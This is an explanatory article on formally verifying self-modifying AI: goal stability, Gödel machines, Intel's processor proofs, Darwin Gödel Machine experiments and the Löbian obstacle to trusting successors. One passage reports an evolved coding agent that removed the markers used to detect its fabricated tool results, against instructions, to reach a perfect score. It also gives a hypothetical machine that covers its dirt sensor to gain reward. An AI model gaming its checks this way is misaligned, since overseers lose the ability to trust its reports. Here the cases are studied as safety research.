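# Formal Verification of AGI: Proving Safety Properties and Goal Stability

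## Why prove that an AI will keep its goals

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property, called the specification. Chip designers use it to show that a circuit multiplies correctly for every pair of inputs, including pairs that are never tested. Since the early 2000s, a few researchers have proposed a far more ambitious use, in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains, would change its own code only after proving that the change leaves its goals intact.

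The proposal concerns self-modification, in which a system rewrites its own code, including the code that decides on further rewrites. The resulting agent is called the successor, as is any new agent that the original builds. Researchers usually represent an agent's goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible. Goal stability means that the goals stay the same through self-modification.

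Yudkowsky (2006), a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that being able to edit its own source code does not give an AI a motive to change its goals. He made the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published by Oxford University Press in 2008, in response to people who often told him that such an AI would discard whatever goals its makers gave it. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. An agent likewise judges a proposed change of goals by its current goals, and by that standard the change will usually look bad. The remaining risk is an accident, in which the agent means to keep its goals but makes a mistake in the rewrite.

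### How small errors add up

Suppose each rewrite corrupts the goals with probability $p$, independently of the others. The goals then survive $n$ rewrites with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If each rewrite independently has a probability $p$ of changing an AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive $n$ rewrites is $(1-p)^n$. For small $p$, this depends almost entirely on the product $np$, so the chance is about 37% both for $p = 0.001$ over 1,000 rewrites and for $p$ of one in a million over a million rewrites. When $np$ reaches 10, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. For a 99% chance of survival over a million rewrites, $p$ would have to be roughly one in a hundred million.

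Testing is a poor way to establish a number that small. To be 95% confident of it, the developer would have to inspect about 300 million sample rewrites and find none corrupted. The samples would also have to resemble future rewrites, which is doubtful for a system that keeps getting better at rewriting itself. Even ordinary hardware has too many possible inputs to test them all. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, note that a single floating-point instruction on two 80-bit numbers has $2^{160}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{48}$. All the simulation that Intel runs on a large server farm before manufacture is equivalent to a few minutes of running time on one finished chip.

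In the chapter, Yudkowsky wrote only of an AI that might remain "knowably stable in its goals" after a large number of self-modifications, and he gave no such formula. He explained the worry about accumulating risk in a 2013 post introducing a MIRI paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, where he wrote that no self-modification should add a significant independent component to the total probability of catastrophe. He therefore considered statistical testing unsuitable for changes that could, for example, affect how the code represents the goals. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a 2015 survey of safety proposals by Sotala and Yampolskiy, adds that even mild goal drift might be catastrophic, particularly where no outside feedback corrects it.

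The argument that small risks add up over many rewrites assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the rewriting procedure contains a flaw that ruins the goals early on, and a 99% chance that it contains none. The goals then have a 99% chance of surviving whether the system rewrites itself a hundred times or a hundred million times. The chance of failure could also fall with each rewrite. If it is 0.01, then 0.001, then 0.0001 and so on, the total chance of failure stays under 2% however many rewrites there are. An agent that grew more careful as it grew more capable might follow this pattern, but something has to make it more careful, and a rewrite that damaged its standards of care would end the pattern.

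One line of work uses statistics to control the total error. *SGM* (2025) describes a "statistical Gödel machine" that controls error across an open-ended sequence of edits and leaves the system unchanged when an edit fails certification. On the image-recognition benchmark CIFAR-100, it certified a gain of 5.5 percentage points in a stress test with 30 random seeds. On ImageNet-100, it rejected a promising edit that failed confirmation. Accumulated error alone therefore does not make proofs necessary. But benchmark accuracy is easy to measure repeatedly, and nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an AGI still has its original goals.

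The formula also leaves out repair. If people inspected the system every hundred rewrites and undid any damage, they would in effect restart the count. The system might also repair itself, with the tenth generation fixing an error made by the third. This is least likely to work when the error is in the code that judges rewrites, because the system would then be checking for errors against a faulty standard.

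Finally, the formula treats every corruption as a total loss. Sotala and Yampolskiy make their case conditional on human values being complex and fragile, where "fragile" means that getting them slightly wrong loses much of what people care about. Someone who rejects those claims should count only the corruptions that do serious harm, which makes $p$ smaller, perhaps by a lot.

### What a proof changes

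A formal system is a set of axioms and inference rules from which theorems follow mechanically. A simple program can therefore check each step of a proof, and Yudkowsky wrote in the chapter that a machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is just as reliable as one of ten. The remaining risk is mostly in the axioms, which may describe the machine and its surroundings incorrectly.

Suppose every rewrite comes with a proof from the same axioms, and let $q$ be the probability that those axioms are wrong in some way that matters. The goals then survive with probability of at least about $1-q$, regardless of the number of rewrites, $n$. The developer takes one risk instead of a million small ones, but if the axioms are wrong, all the proofs may fail together. In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky disclaimed any "chimera of absolute safety-feeling". He restricted the idea to certain kinds of self-modification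 at some stages of development, arguing that early rewrites happen inside a computer chip, a highly deterministic environment where it is feasible to find true axioms.

### The verify-before-modify rule

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a rule under which an agent rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite preserves both its goals and the rule itself. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a similar design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

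Induction shows how the rule would protect a whole chain of successors $A_0, A_1, A_2, \dots$. Here, $G(A)$ means "agent $A$ has the original goals" and $R(A)$ means "agent $A$ obeys the rule".

- The designers establish $G(A_0)$ and $R(A_0)$ for the agent they build.
- Suppose $G(A_n)$ and $R(A_n)$ hold. If $A_n$ never rewrites itself, the chain stops there with its goals intact. If it does, then by $R(A_n)$ it has already proved both $G(A_{n+1})$ and $R(A_{n+1})$. Provided that whatever it proves is true, both hold of the successor.

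So every agent in the chain has the original goals, however long the chain is, and the designers only had to examine the first agent.

If the rule isn't required to preserve itself, the induction fails after the first step. $A_0$ would prove only $G(A_1)$. $A_1$ would have the right goals but might accept its next rewrite without a proof, and $A_2$ could then have any goals at all. This could happen even if $A_1$ had no defect, because proofs are slow and an agent in a hurry to do good could sincerely decide that it can manage without them.

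### Two limits from logic

The induction depends on the assumption that "whatever it proves is true". A formal system is sound if all its theorems are true. Consistency is a weaker property, which requires only that the system prove no contradiction. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. For example, if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, adding the axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" produces a system that is also consistent but has a false axiom. The rule therefore needs soundness, because a proof of $G(A_{n+1})$ in a system that is merely consistent does not guarantee that $G(A_{n+1})$ is true.

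Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that if a formal system is consistent, has axioms and rules that a program can list, and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, then it cannot prove its own consistency. It cannot prove its own soundness either, because soundness implies consistency. People outside the chain can assume that the system is sound and run the induction. This is harder for an agent inside the chain, which has to reason about a successor that uses the same system. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's, makes the difficulty precise.

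The other limit comes from computability. Rice's theorem (1953) applies to properties that depend on what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program correctly multiplies its two inputs. For any program $P$, we could build a new program that runs $P$ to the end, ignores the result, and then multiplies its own two inputs. The new program multiplies correctly exactly when $P$ eventually stops. The checker could therefore decide whether any program stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

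Rice's theorem also applies to "has the original goals" if that is read as a property of behaviour, but this doesn't defeat the proposal. Yudkowsky raised the point himself and answered that engineers can still build chips that multiply because they deliberately use designs they can understand. The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right verdict on every program, but the verify-before-modify rule needs proofs only for the rewrites the agent actually makes. When the agent finds no proof, it leaves its code alone, so it passes up some rewrites that would have been harmless. How much this limits the agent is a practical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

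### What Intel proved about a processor

Proofs about large engineered systems already exist. The chapter cites the verification of chips with 155 million transistors. In 2006, a human engineer chose each intermediate step in that work, a theorem prover generated a formal proof of it, and a simple verifier checked the result. AI has since done much more of the proving. When OpenAI settled a long-standing question about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid dynamics, it posted a machine-checkable proof alongside the readable one, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, a post on John D. Cook's blog.

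Intel's verification of its Core i7 processor is a useful case because the engineers reported what they missed. Kaivola and colleagues verified the execution cluster, which carries out the data computations for all of the chip's more than 2,700 microinstructions (the small operations that make up each instruction). The work took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people on it at any time. It entirely replaced the usual testing to coverage targets.

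For each microinstruction, and each port through which the processor can issue it, they proved a statement of this form for every possible run of the circuit:

$$D \wedge D_E \wedge D_I \;\Rightarrow\; \text{result} = \mathit{spec}(\text{operation}, \text{source data}).$$

Here $D$ stands for basic constraints, $D_E$ for assumptions about the rest of the processor and $D_I$ for assumptions about the cluster's own internal state. To justify $D_I$, the engineers found an invariant with roughly 800 parts and proved that it holds once the circuit has started up and that each step preserves it. This is the same kind of induction as above, applied to a real circuit. They could check $D_E$ only against simulations of the full chip, and those checks led them to correct many of the assumptions.

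All of this verification was done on a model of the circuit, which software compiled from the designers' source code at roughly the level of logic gates. The actual silicon can differ from the model for electrical and physical reasons. Three bugs reached silicon, the fewest of any cluster on the chip, and full-chip testing caught two others that the verifiers had missed. Two of the five were missed because the relevant proofs were not finished in time, and the other three because the specifications were wrong. In one of those three, the circuit and its specification had both inherited material from an earlier project and both lacked an intended change, so they matched even though both were wrong.

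Intel has continued to use this kind of verification and, according to its slides *Chips with Confidence*, applies it to virtually all its processor and graphics datapaths. This suggests that proofs can reach industrial size, but the result transfers less well to AGI than one might hope. Intel's engineers began with two volumes of documentation on what each instruction should do, and most of the bugs they missed still came from the specifications.

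### Keeping a goal and having a good one

An AGI's specification would have to contain its goals, and nothing discussed so far shows whether those goals are good. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which the AI does not work the way its builders think it does, from philosophical failure, in which they try to build the wrong thing, so that even success would help nobody. He thought the line between the two was thin because working out what one wants often takes deep technical understanding. Proofs of goal stability address technical failure.

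Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss a machine programmed to maximize the satisfaction of human preferences, which might modify people's brains to give them desires that are very easy to satisfy. If that machine followed the verify-before-modify rule and had a flawless theorem prover, every theorem it proved would be true, and its millionth successor would have the same utility function as the original. That successor would be just as likely to modify people's brains. If its developers noticed the problem, the rule would also stop them from correcting the utility function, because any correction would change it.

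## The Gödel machine: rewriting code only after a proof

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003, final version 2006) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The name refers to Kurt Gödel's 1931 self-referential formulas, because the machine proves theorems about its own code.

The machine starts with two programs that share its running time. The initial policy interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that it is better. The machine can overwrite both programs.

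The machine has a single life of $T$ time steps. At every moment, its goal is to make a utility function $u$ as high as possible, typically the expected sum of all rewards $r$ from now until the end of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\!\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\; s, Env\right].$$

Here $s$ is the machine's state (every bit in its memory), $Env$ is the state of the environment, and $E_\mu$ is an average over the ways the environment might behave. The designer can choose a different $u$, such as one that scores the worst case instead of the average.

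### Axioms and instructions

Every proof starts from axioms that the designer writes into the initial code.

- Hardware axioms describe how each computing step changes the memory. For example, the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps or the counter overflows.
- Reward axioms put values on inputs and costs on computation and actions. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits both equal 1.
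- Environment axioms restrict how the surroundings can respond. They may assume only that some computable process produces the inputs, or they may describe a fully predictable world.
- Initial-state axioms list what is in memory at the first step, including the machine's own program. This isn't circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
- Utility axioms define $u$, which also counts the cost of searching for proofs.

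The designer adds the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. The searcher then tries small programs, called proof techniques, that output proofs. They have six special instructions, including `get-axiom`, which adds an axiom to the proof, `apply-rule`, which derives a new theorem from two earlier ones, and `delete-theorem`, which frees memory. Another, `set-switchprog`, stores a candidate program, called *switchprog*, that would carry out the rewrite. Only the special instructions can write to the proof, so no invalid step can get in.

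The remaining two instructions connect the proof to the running machine. `state2theorem` reads a stretch of memory and adds a theorem such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555". This lets the machine use what it observes, and sometimes learn a program's output by running the program. The bits may change while the instruction is reading them, which could put a falsehood into the proof, so `state2theorem` first checks that the stretch will stay unchanged while it reads, and does nothing if it won't.

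`check` tests whether the latest theorem is a target theorem, which has the form

$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(\mathit{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1)\oplus(\mathit{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)].$$

The switchbit is a single bit in memory, and $s(t_1)\oplus(\mathit{switchbit}=1)$ means the machine's state at time $t_1$ with that bit set to 1. The theorem states that running *switchprog* at time $t_1$ has higher utility than continuing with the present code. If enough time remains before $t_1$, `check` sets the bit, waits until $t_1$ has passed, and hands control to *switchprog*. *Switchprog* can then overwrite the policy, the axioms, the proof searcher and everything else except what the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

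### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's main result, Theorem 4.1, is that if the axioms are consistent, starting any rewrite that the machine makes after proving a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one later.

The proof compares the machine's two options, to switch or to keep searching. The utility of searching already accounts for the rewards that the old policy earns in the meantime, any better program that the search finds, and the rewrites that this program would make. If waiting for a better program were worthwhile, the right-hand side of the target theorem would be at least as large as the left, and the machine could not have proved the inequality.

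That last step needs soundness, or at least that every target theorem the machine proves is true. If the axioms are only consistent, a mistaken reward axiom could still let the machine prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. "Global" is also weaker than it sounds, because the theorem compares a rewrite only with what this particular searcher would go on to find, and not with far better programs it would never reach.

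The left-hand side looks ahead in the same way. Schmidhuber used this to answer the question of what stops a later rewrite from being destructive. A switch that led to a destructive rewrite would have low utility, so the machine would have no proof in favour of making it. He concluded that a single proof covers all later rewrites that the present one affects. But to give such a proof, the machine has to reason about rewrites that its future code will justify with proofs not yet found, which raises the Löbian obstacle.

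### A machine with 900 steps left

Suppose a machine lives for 1,000 steps, and at step 100 it is earning 1 reward every 10 steps. It has found a rewrite that would take 100 steps without reward and then let it earn 1 reward every 5 steps.

| Choice at step 100 | Reward over the remaining 900 steps |
|---|---|
| Switch now | $800/5 = 160$ |
| Never switch | $900/10 = 90$ |
| Switch after $k$ more steps | $k/10 + (800-k)/5 = 160 - k/10$ |

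Suppose the axioms also state that no program earns more than 1 reward every 5 steps and that no rewrite takes fewer than 100 steps. Switching to any other program the searcher might find would then take at least as many steps and earn no more. Waiting takes at least one step, so it yields at most 159.9. The target theorem follows from a few lines of arithmetic.

Without the bound on earnings, the searcher might find a program ten steps later that earns 1 reward every 2 steps. Waiting for it would yield $1 + 790/2 = 396$. Without the bound on switching time, the searcher might find a rewrite that takes no time, and waiting for that would be better if it found it within the next 200 steps. To prove the target theorem, the machine would have to show that neither will happen. That requires predicting the result of a search it hasn't run, and often there may be no quicker way to do that than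 to run the search.

Smaller rewrites are easier to justify. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The proof has to show only that switching has higher utility than waiting, not the exact utility of either. If the new code keeps the searcher, the machine can still find most of what it would have found by waiting, so those discoveries largely cancel out in the comparison. Schmidhuber also allows a version of the target theorem with $\geq$ in place of $>$, which permits any rewrite that is provably no worse than waiting.

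### How long the search takes

The initial searcher gives each proof technique $w$ a probability $P(w)$. If there are $K$ possible instructions and $w$ is $l$ instructions long, then $P(w) = K^{-l}$. In phase $i$ of the search, it runs each technique with $P(w) \geq 2^{-i}$ for at most $2^i P(w)$ steps, then undoes the technique's changes to working memory.

The probabilities add up to at most 1, so phase $i$ takes at most about $2^i$ steps. Suppose $w$ needs $f(k)$ steps to produce a proof of difficulty $k$. It finishes in the first phase where $2^i \geq f(k)/P(w)$. All the phases through that one take fewer than $4f(k)/P(w)$ steps in total, apart from overhead, so the search takes $O(f(k)/P(w))$ steps.

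Schmidhuber calls this an optimal order of complexity because $1/P(w)$ does not depend on $k$. But $1/P(w)$ can be enormous. With 10 possible instructions and a technique 20 instructions long, it is $10^{20}$. If the technique itself takes a million steps, the search takes about $10^{26}$ steps, or about 3 billion years at a billion steps a second. For a technique half as long with the same running time, the search would take just under four months.

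A Gödel machine can in principle replace its proof searcher with a faster one. Schmidhuber counts this as its main advantage over earlier designs by Marcus Hutter, in which the proof search is fixed. But the machine has to find its first improvement with the original, slow searcher. Schmidhuber's paper ends with the practical question of which useful theorems to supply as axioms, so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them.

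A better initial searcher would also help, and the optimality theorem allows any choice of searcher. If a searcher gave the technique in this example a probability of one in a thousand, it would need only a few seconds. A good AI theorem prover might come much closer to that than blind enumeration, but the prover would still need axioms that describe the environment correctly.

### What the machine protects

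The verify-before-modify rule requires every successor to keep both the original goals and the rule itself. A Gödel machine only has to prove that a rewrite scores higher on its present utility function, and some drastic changes could pass that test. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may even replace the utility function, if it can prove that doing so scores higher on the old one. For example, the old function might take an hour to evaluate when a quick approximation would lead to the same choices. The machine may also delete most of its code, including the proof searcher, if reward comes from repeating one act as fast as possible.

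The Gödel machine cannot, however, switch to a bogus utility function that assigns huge rewards, because it judges the switch by its present utility function. This is Yudkowsky's argument about the murder pill, with a formal proof in place of the agent's own judgement.

The same protection applies to a badly chosen utility function. Designers who want a clean floor might define reward as the signal from a dirt sensor. If covering the sensor provably yields more reward than cleaning, the machine will switch to a program that covers it.

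### Schmidhuber's limits and replies

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. For some environments and utility functions, it can never prove a target theorem. He replies that without a proof, "humans cannot do much either". This isn't convincing, since engineers constantly adopt changes that they have tested but never proved useful, and a machine that requires proofs cannot adopt such changes.

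Schmidhuber has a better reply to the objection from Rice's theorem, which on the most extreme reading implies that only trivial improvements can be proved. He points out that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life encounters only finitely many events. This removes the objection in principle, although there can still be far too many cases to check.

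Schmidhuber also concedes that physical hardware makes errors, and he proposes a probabilistic version of the machine in which each theorem holds only with some probability. This version is probably the most realistic, but it brings back the problem of accumulating risk. The utility function can take this risk into account if the axioms describe the errors correctly.

### The attempt to build one

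Bas Steunebrink worked with Schmidhuber on an implementation of the Gödel machine at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. In MIRI's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), he described Sleight, a system that lets a running program inspect and change its own code, its variables and the list of functions it is currently executing. Sleight divides the computation into very small blocks and can interrupt it between any two. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program had about 50 million chances a second to examine itself.

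Steunebrink considered that part of the problem solved, but the Gödel machine was unfinished. He was still encoding a description of how the system works inside a program that the system runs, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He also wondered how well existing theorem provers would work, because they generally assume that what they reason about does not change, and here that would include the prover itself as it ran. He doubted that anyone would just start such a program and wait for results, and thought that people might have to raise AI systems somewhat like children, testing and correcting them along the way.

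According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible implementation of the Gödel machine remained out of reach until agents built on large language models arrived. But those agents became feasible by dropping the requirement for a proof before each rewrite.

### Testing rewrites instead of proving them

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known example in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They argue that in practice nobody can prove whether a change to an AI system will help. For instance, an extra testing tool may help a coding agent in the setup it was designed for but confuse the agent in another. They therefore test each modified agent on programming tasks.

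The system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that calls a language model, and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Neither the language model nor the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive changes.

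After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks in existing Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The gains did not depend on one language model. When Zhang and colleagues substituted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. Two of the steps that led to the best SWE-bench agent had lowered the score, and a Gödel machine could have taken them only with a proof that they would help later.

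These scores measure how well an agent codes today, whereas a target theorem covers everything a rewrite leads to. To connect the two, Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that code better are also better at improving themselves.

The researchers also report a case in which the score rose without the intended improvement. The language model sometimes made up the results of tools it had never run, and the researchers set the system to fix this. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers used to detect made-up results, despite instructions to leave them alone, and the underlying problem remained. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents because they had found that such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. If the utility function had been this same score, requiring a proof would not have prevented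 the rewrite, because the rewrite did raise the score.

Later systems mostly try to choose or produce better modifications. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, but the system can only estimate it from the descendants it has tested. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases its modifications on evidence from several tasks and from other lines of descent, instead of a single failure. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% and 78.3% for two later systems on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, but the underlying language models differ, so it is hard to tell how much the methods contributed.

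Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, also made the improvement procedure editable, so the system can change how it decides what to modify. An improvement procedure that had evolved on other tasks was able to raise the score on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, from 0 to 0.63 in 50 rounds. The original procedure typically produced no improvement. Part of the gain came from learning the required answer format, since the starting agent scored zero for failing to follow it. In the main experiments, the agents could not change how the system evaluated them or chose which agents to modify next.

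The statistical Gödel machine restores part of the guarantee that these systems give up. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept a change only after it passes a test on fresh data, and they limit the probability of ever accepting a change that doesn't help to a chosen level $\delta$. One way to do this is to allow the $k$-th test an error probability of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

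These allowances never add up to more than $\delta$, however many tests there are. With $\delta = 5\%$, the first test gets 2.5% and the second about 0.8%. Later tests need more comparisons, but the number grows slowly. By the paper's formula for a simple test, about 240,000 comparisons are enough to give the first test a 90% chance of accepting a one-percentage-point improvement, and about 630,000 are enough for the thousandth. When Wu and colleagues skipped this step in a numerical experiment and adopted changes after a quick screening on eight tasks, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that didn't help.

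The revised paper treats the certificates from its earlier experiments with many random seeds as unresolved, which weakens the case for the CIFAR-100 gain. The guarantee also covers less than Schmidhuber's theorem because it is based only on comparing the new version with the old one on a fixed measure, without considering what further searching might have found. It requires the evaluator, the test data and the record of error allowances to stay out of the system's reach, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof checker.

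## The Löbian obstacle: why an agent cannot simply trust its successor's proofs

A Gödel machine that rewrites its own proof checker has to judge a successor by proofs the successor has not yet found. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), the MIRI draft that *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduced. A tiling agent approves building agents much like itself, with similar goals, which approve similar agents in turn. The most straightforward design fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

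### Two registers and a successor

Imagine an agent that can write a number into each of two registers. If the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, the agent earns \$20. If it leaves the registers alone, it gets nothing, and if it writes anything else, it loses \$1,000. The answer is 2 and 6, but the agent doesn't know that yet. One mistake cancels fifty successes, so a careful agent writes a pair only after proving that the pair is correct.

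This agent, $A_1$, considers building a second agent, $A_0$, to do the job. $A_0$ searches its own formal system for a proof that some pair earns the \$20. If it finds one, it writes that pair; otherwise, it leaves the registers unchanged. Most people would let $A_1$ build $A_0$, since the worst likely outcome seems to be that $A_0$ finds no proof and earns nothing.

$A_1$ can't reach this conclusion by working out which pair $A_0$ will write, because it would then have solved the puzzle and would not need $A_0$. MIRI's *New report* (2015) makes the broader point that an agent can reason about smarter successors only in general terms, because it would have to be at least as smart as they are to foresee everything they would do. This is called the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

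So $A_1$ has to argue from $A_0$'s design. Let $W(b)$ mean "writing the pair $b$ earns the \$20", and let $\Box_0 W(b)$ mean "$A_0$'s formal system proves $W(b)$".

1. If $A_0$ writes $b$, then $\Box_0 W(b)$, because $A_0$ writes nothing without a proof.
2. If $\Box_0 W(b)$, then $W(b)$.
3. Therefore, if $A_0$ writes $b$, then $W(b)$.

Step 1 follows from $A_0$'s source code. Step 2 is the inference from "$A_0$ proved that this act succeeds" to "this act succeeds". $A_1$ needs this inference for every pair because it doesn't know which pair $A_0$ will choose.

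The problem arises with a wrong pair, such as 3 and 5. Their product is 15, so $W(3,5)$ is false, and $A_1$ can establish step 2 for this pair only by proving that $A_0$'s system does not prove $W(3,5)$. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including $W(3,5)$, so $A_1$ would have to prove that $A_0$'s system is consistent. If both agents use the same system, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out.

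### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem extends this from false statements to all statements. Let $T$ be a formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic, and write $\vdash$ for "proves". For any statement $\varphi$,

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

In other words, $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only for those statements that it proves anyway.

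Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. If $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, then adding "not $\varphi$" to it causes no contradiction. The enlarged system can prove this too, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. "Not $\varphi$" therefore contradicts $T$, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

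If $A_1$ shared $A_0$'s system and proved step 2 for every pair, that system would also prove that every pair earns the \$20, including 3 and 5. To approve $A_0$ safely, $A_1$ needs a stronger system, which can prove that $A_0$'s conclusions are true.

The simplest solution is to supply a stack of formal systems. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) start with $T_0$, the standard axioms of set theory, and form each $T_{n+1}$ by adding to $T_n$ the axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, and so on down to $T_0$, which allows seven rewrites. The designers could start with $T_{1,000,000}$ instead, but that would still fix the maximum number of rewrites in advance. Each generation would also reason in a weaker system than its parent, even though the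 rewrites are meant to improve the agent.

### Chains that do not run out

The draft describes an infinite descending sequence of systems $T_{-1}, T_{-2}, T_{-3}, \dots$, each of which trusts the next. This trust depends on a condition that holds for every number $n$, such as "$n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory". Each system can check the one case it needs, but an argument like Gödel's shows that every system in the sequence must also prove that the condition fails for some $n$. With the condition about set theory, an agent could rewrite itself forever, but it would believe that set theory is inconsistent.

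In a report listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), Benja Fallenstein removed the false belief by constructing an endless descending sequence of sound systems. Fallenstein and Soares explain that each system trusts the next only about statements of the form "for every $\ell$, $\psi(k,\ell)$", where a program can check each case. Many of the statements one would want an AI to prove have this form, including "At no time $\ell$ has the AI destroyed the world" if the environment is computable.

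Fallenstein's other repair, which the draft presents, uses the same formal system in every generation. The system $T$ has an extra symbol $\kappa$ (kappa), which stands for a whole number that the axioms do not specify. For every property $\varphi$, it has the axiom

$$\kappa > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \forall b\,\big[\Box_T\,\varphi(b,\kappa) \rightarrow \varphi(b,\kappa-1)\big].$$

If $T$ proves something about $\kappa$, the agent may conclude that it is true of $\kappa - 1$. The agent acts only after proving in $T$ that the act is safe for the next $\kappa$ steps.

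Suppose the agent is considering a successor with the same system and the same rule, and has checked that building it is safe and that doing nothing is safe. If $\kappa = 0$, there is nothing to prove. If $\kappa > 0$, building the successor takes one safe step. The successor then either does nothing or performs an act $b$ that $T$ proves safe for $\kappa$ steps, and by the axiom $b$ is safe for $\kappa - 1$ steps. That makes $\kappa$ steps in all, so the agent may build the successor. The successor can use the same argument to approve its own successor, so the design tiles.

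$T$ is consistent because its axioms are true whatever number $\kappa$ stands for. When $\kappa = 0$, the new axioms require nothing. Every theorem of $T$ is therefore true when $\kappa = 0$, which is what the new axioms require when $\kappa = 1$. By the same reasoning, the axioms are true when $\kappa = 2$, and so on.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff nevertheless found this an odd state of belief. $T$ can't prove that $\kappa$ is greater than 0, because it would then prove its own consistency. So the agent acts on a proof of safety for $\kappa$ steps even though it can't prove that $\kappa$ isn't zero. People outside the system can infer that an act provably safe for $\kappa$ steps is safe for every number of steps, since $\kappa$ could be any number, but the agent can't make that inference. MIRI also lists a report by Fallenstein on one version of the $\kappa$ approach in which mathematical strength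 decreases after all.

### The button that nobody presses

Giving an agent more trust in itself to get around Löb's theorem can go wrong, as Fallenstein and Soares show with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway, so it concludes that it can safely wait. The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

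An agent that uses ordinary set theory presses the button at once, because it cannot prove that what its later self proves is true and so cannot justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory solves the paradox. The $\kappa$ agent also presses the button if its goal is for the button to be pressed within $\kappa$ steps. To justify waiting, it would have to prove that the button will still be pressed in time, which is false if $\kappa = 0$.

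The paradox depends on having no deadline. If the button must be pressed by step 100, the agent at step 100 has no later self to rely on and has to press it, so the paradox may not much trouble someone who thinks every real task has a deadline. But the argument requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning takes the form of proofs, so Fallenstein and Soares expect similar problems in other kinds of agent.

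### What happens to the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares also apply the obstacle to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The machine would have to prove its own axioms consistent before rewriting itself into one with the same axioms, and it can't. It could accept successors with weaker axioms, but then the axioms would get weaker with each rewrite, as before.

The other half of the target theorem, the utility of not rewriting, raises another difficulty. If the machine declines a rewrite, it continues as a Gödel machine whose axioms it cannot prove consistent. If those axioms are inconsistent, the machine could prove any program useful, and by luck it might pick the best one. Since the present machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that rewriting now is strictly better than continuing.

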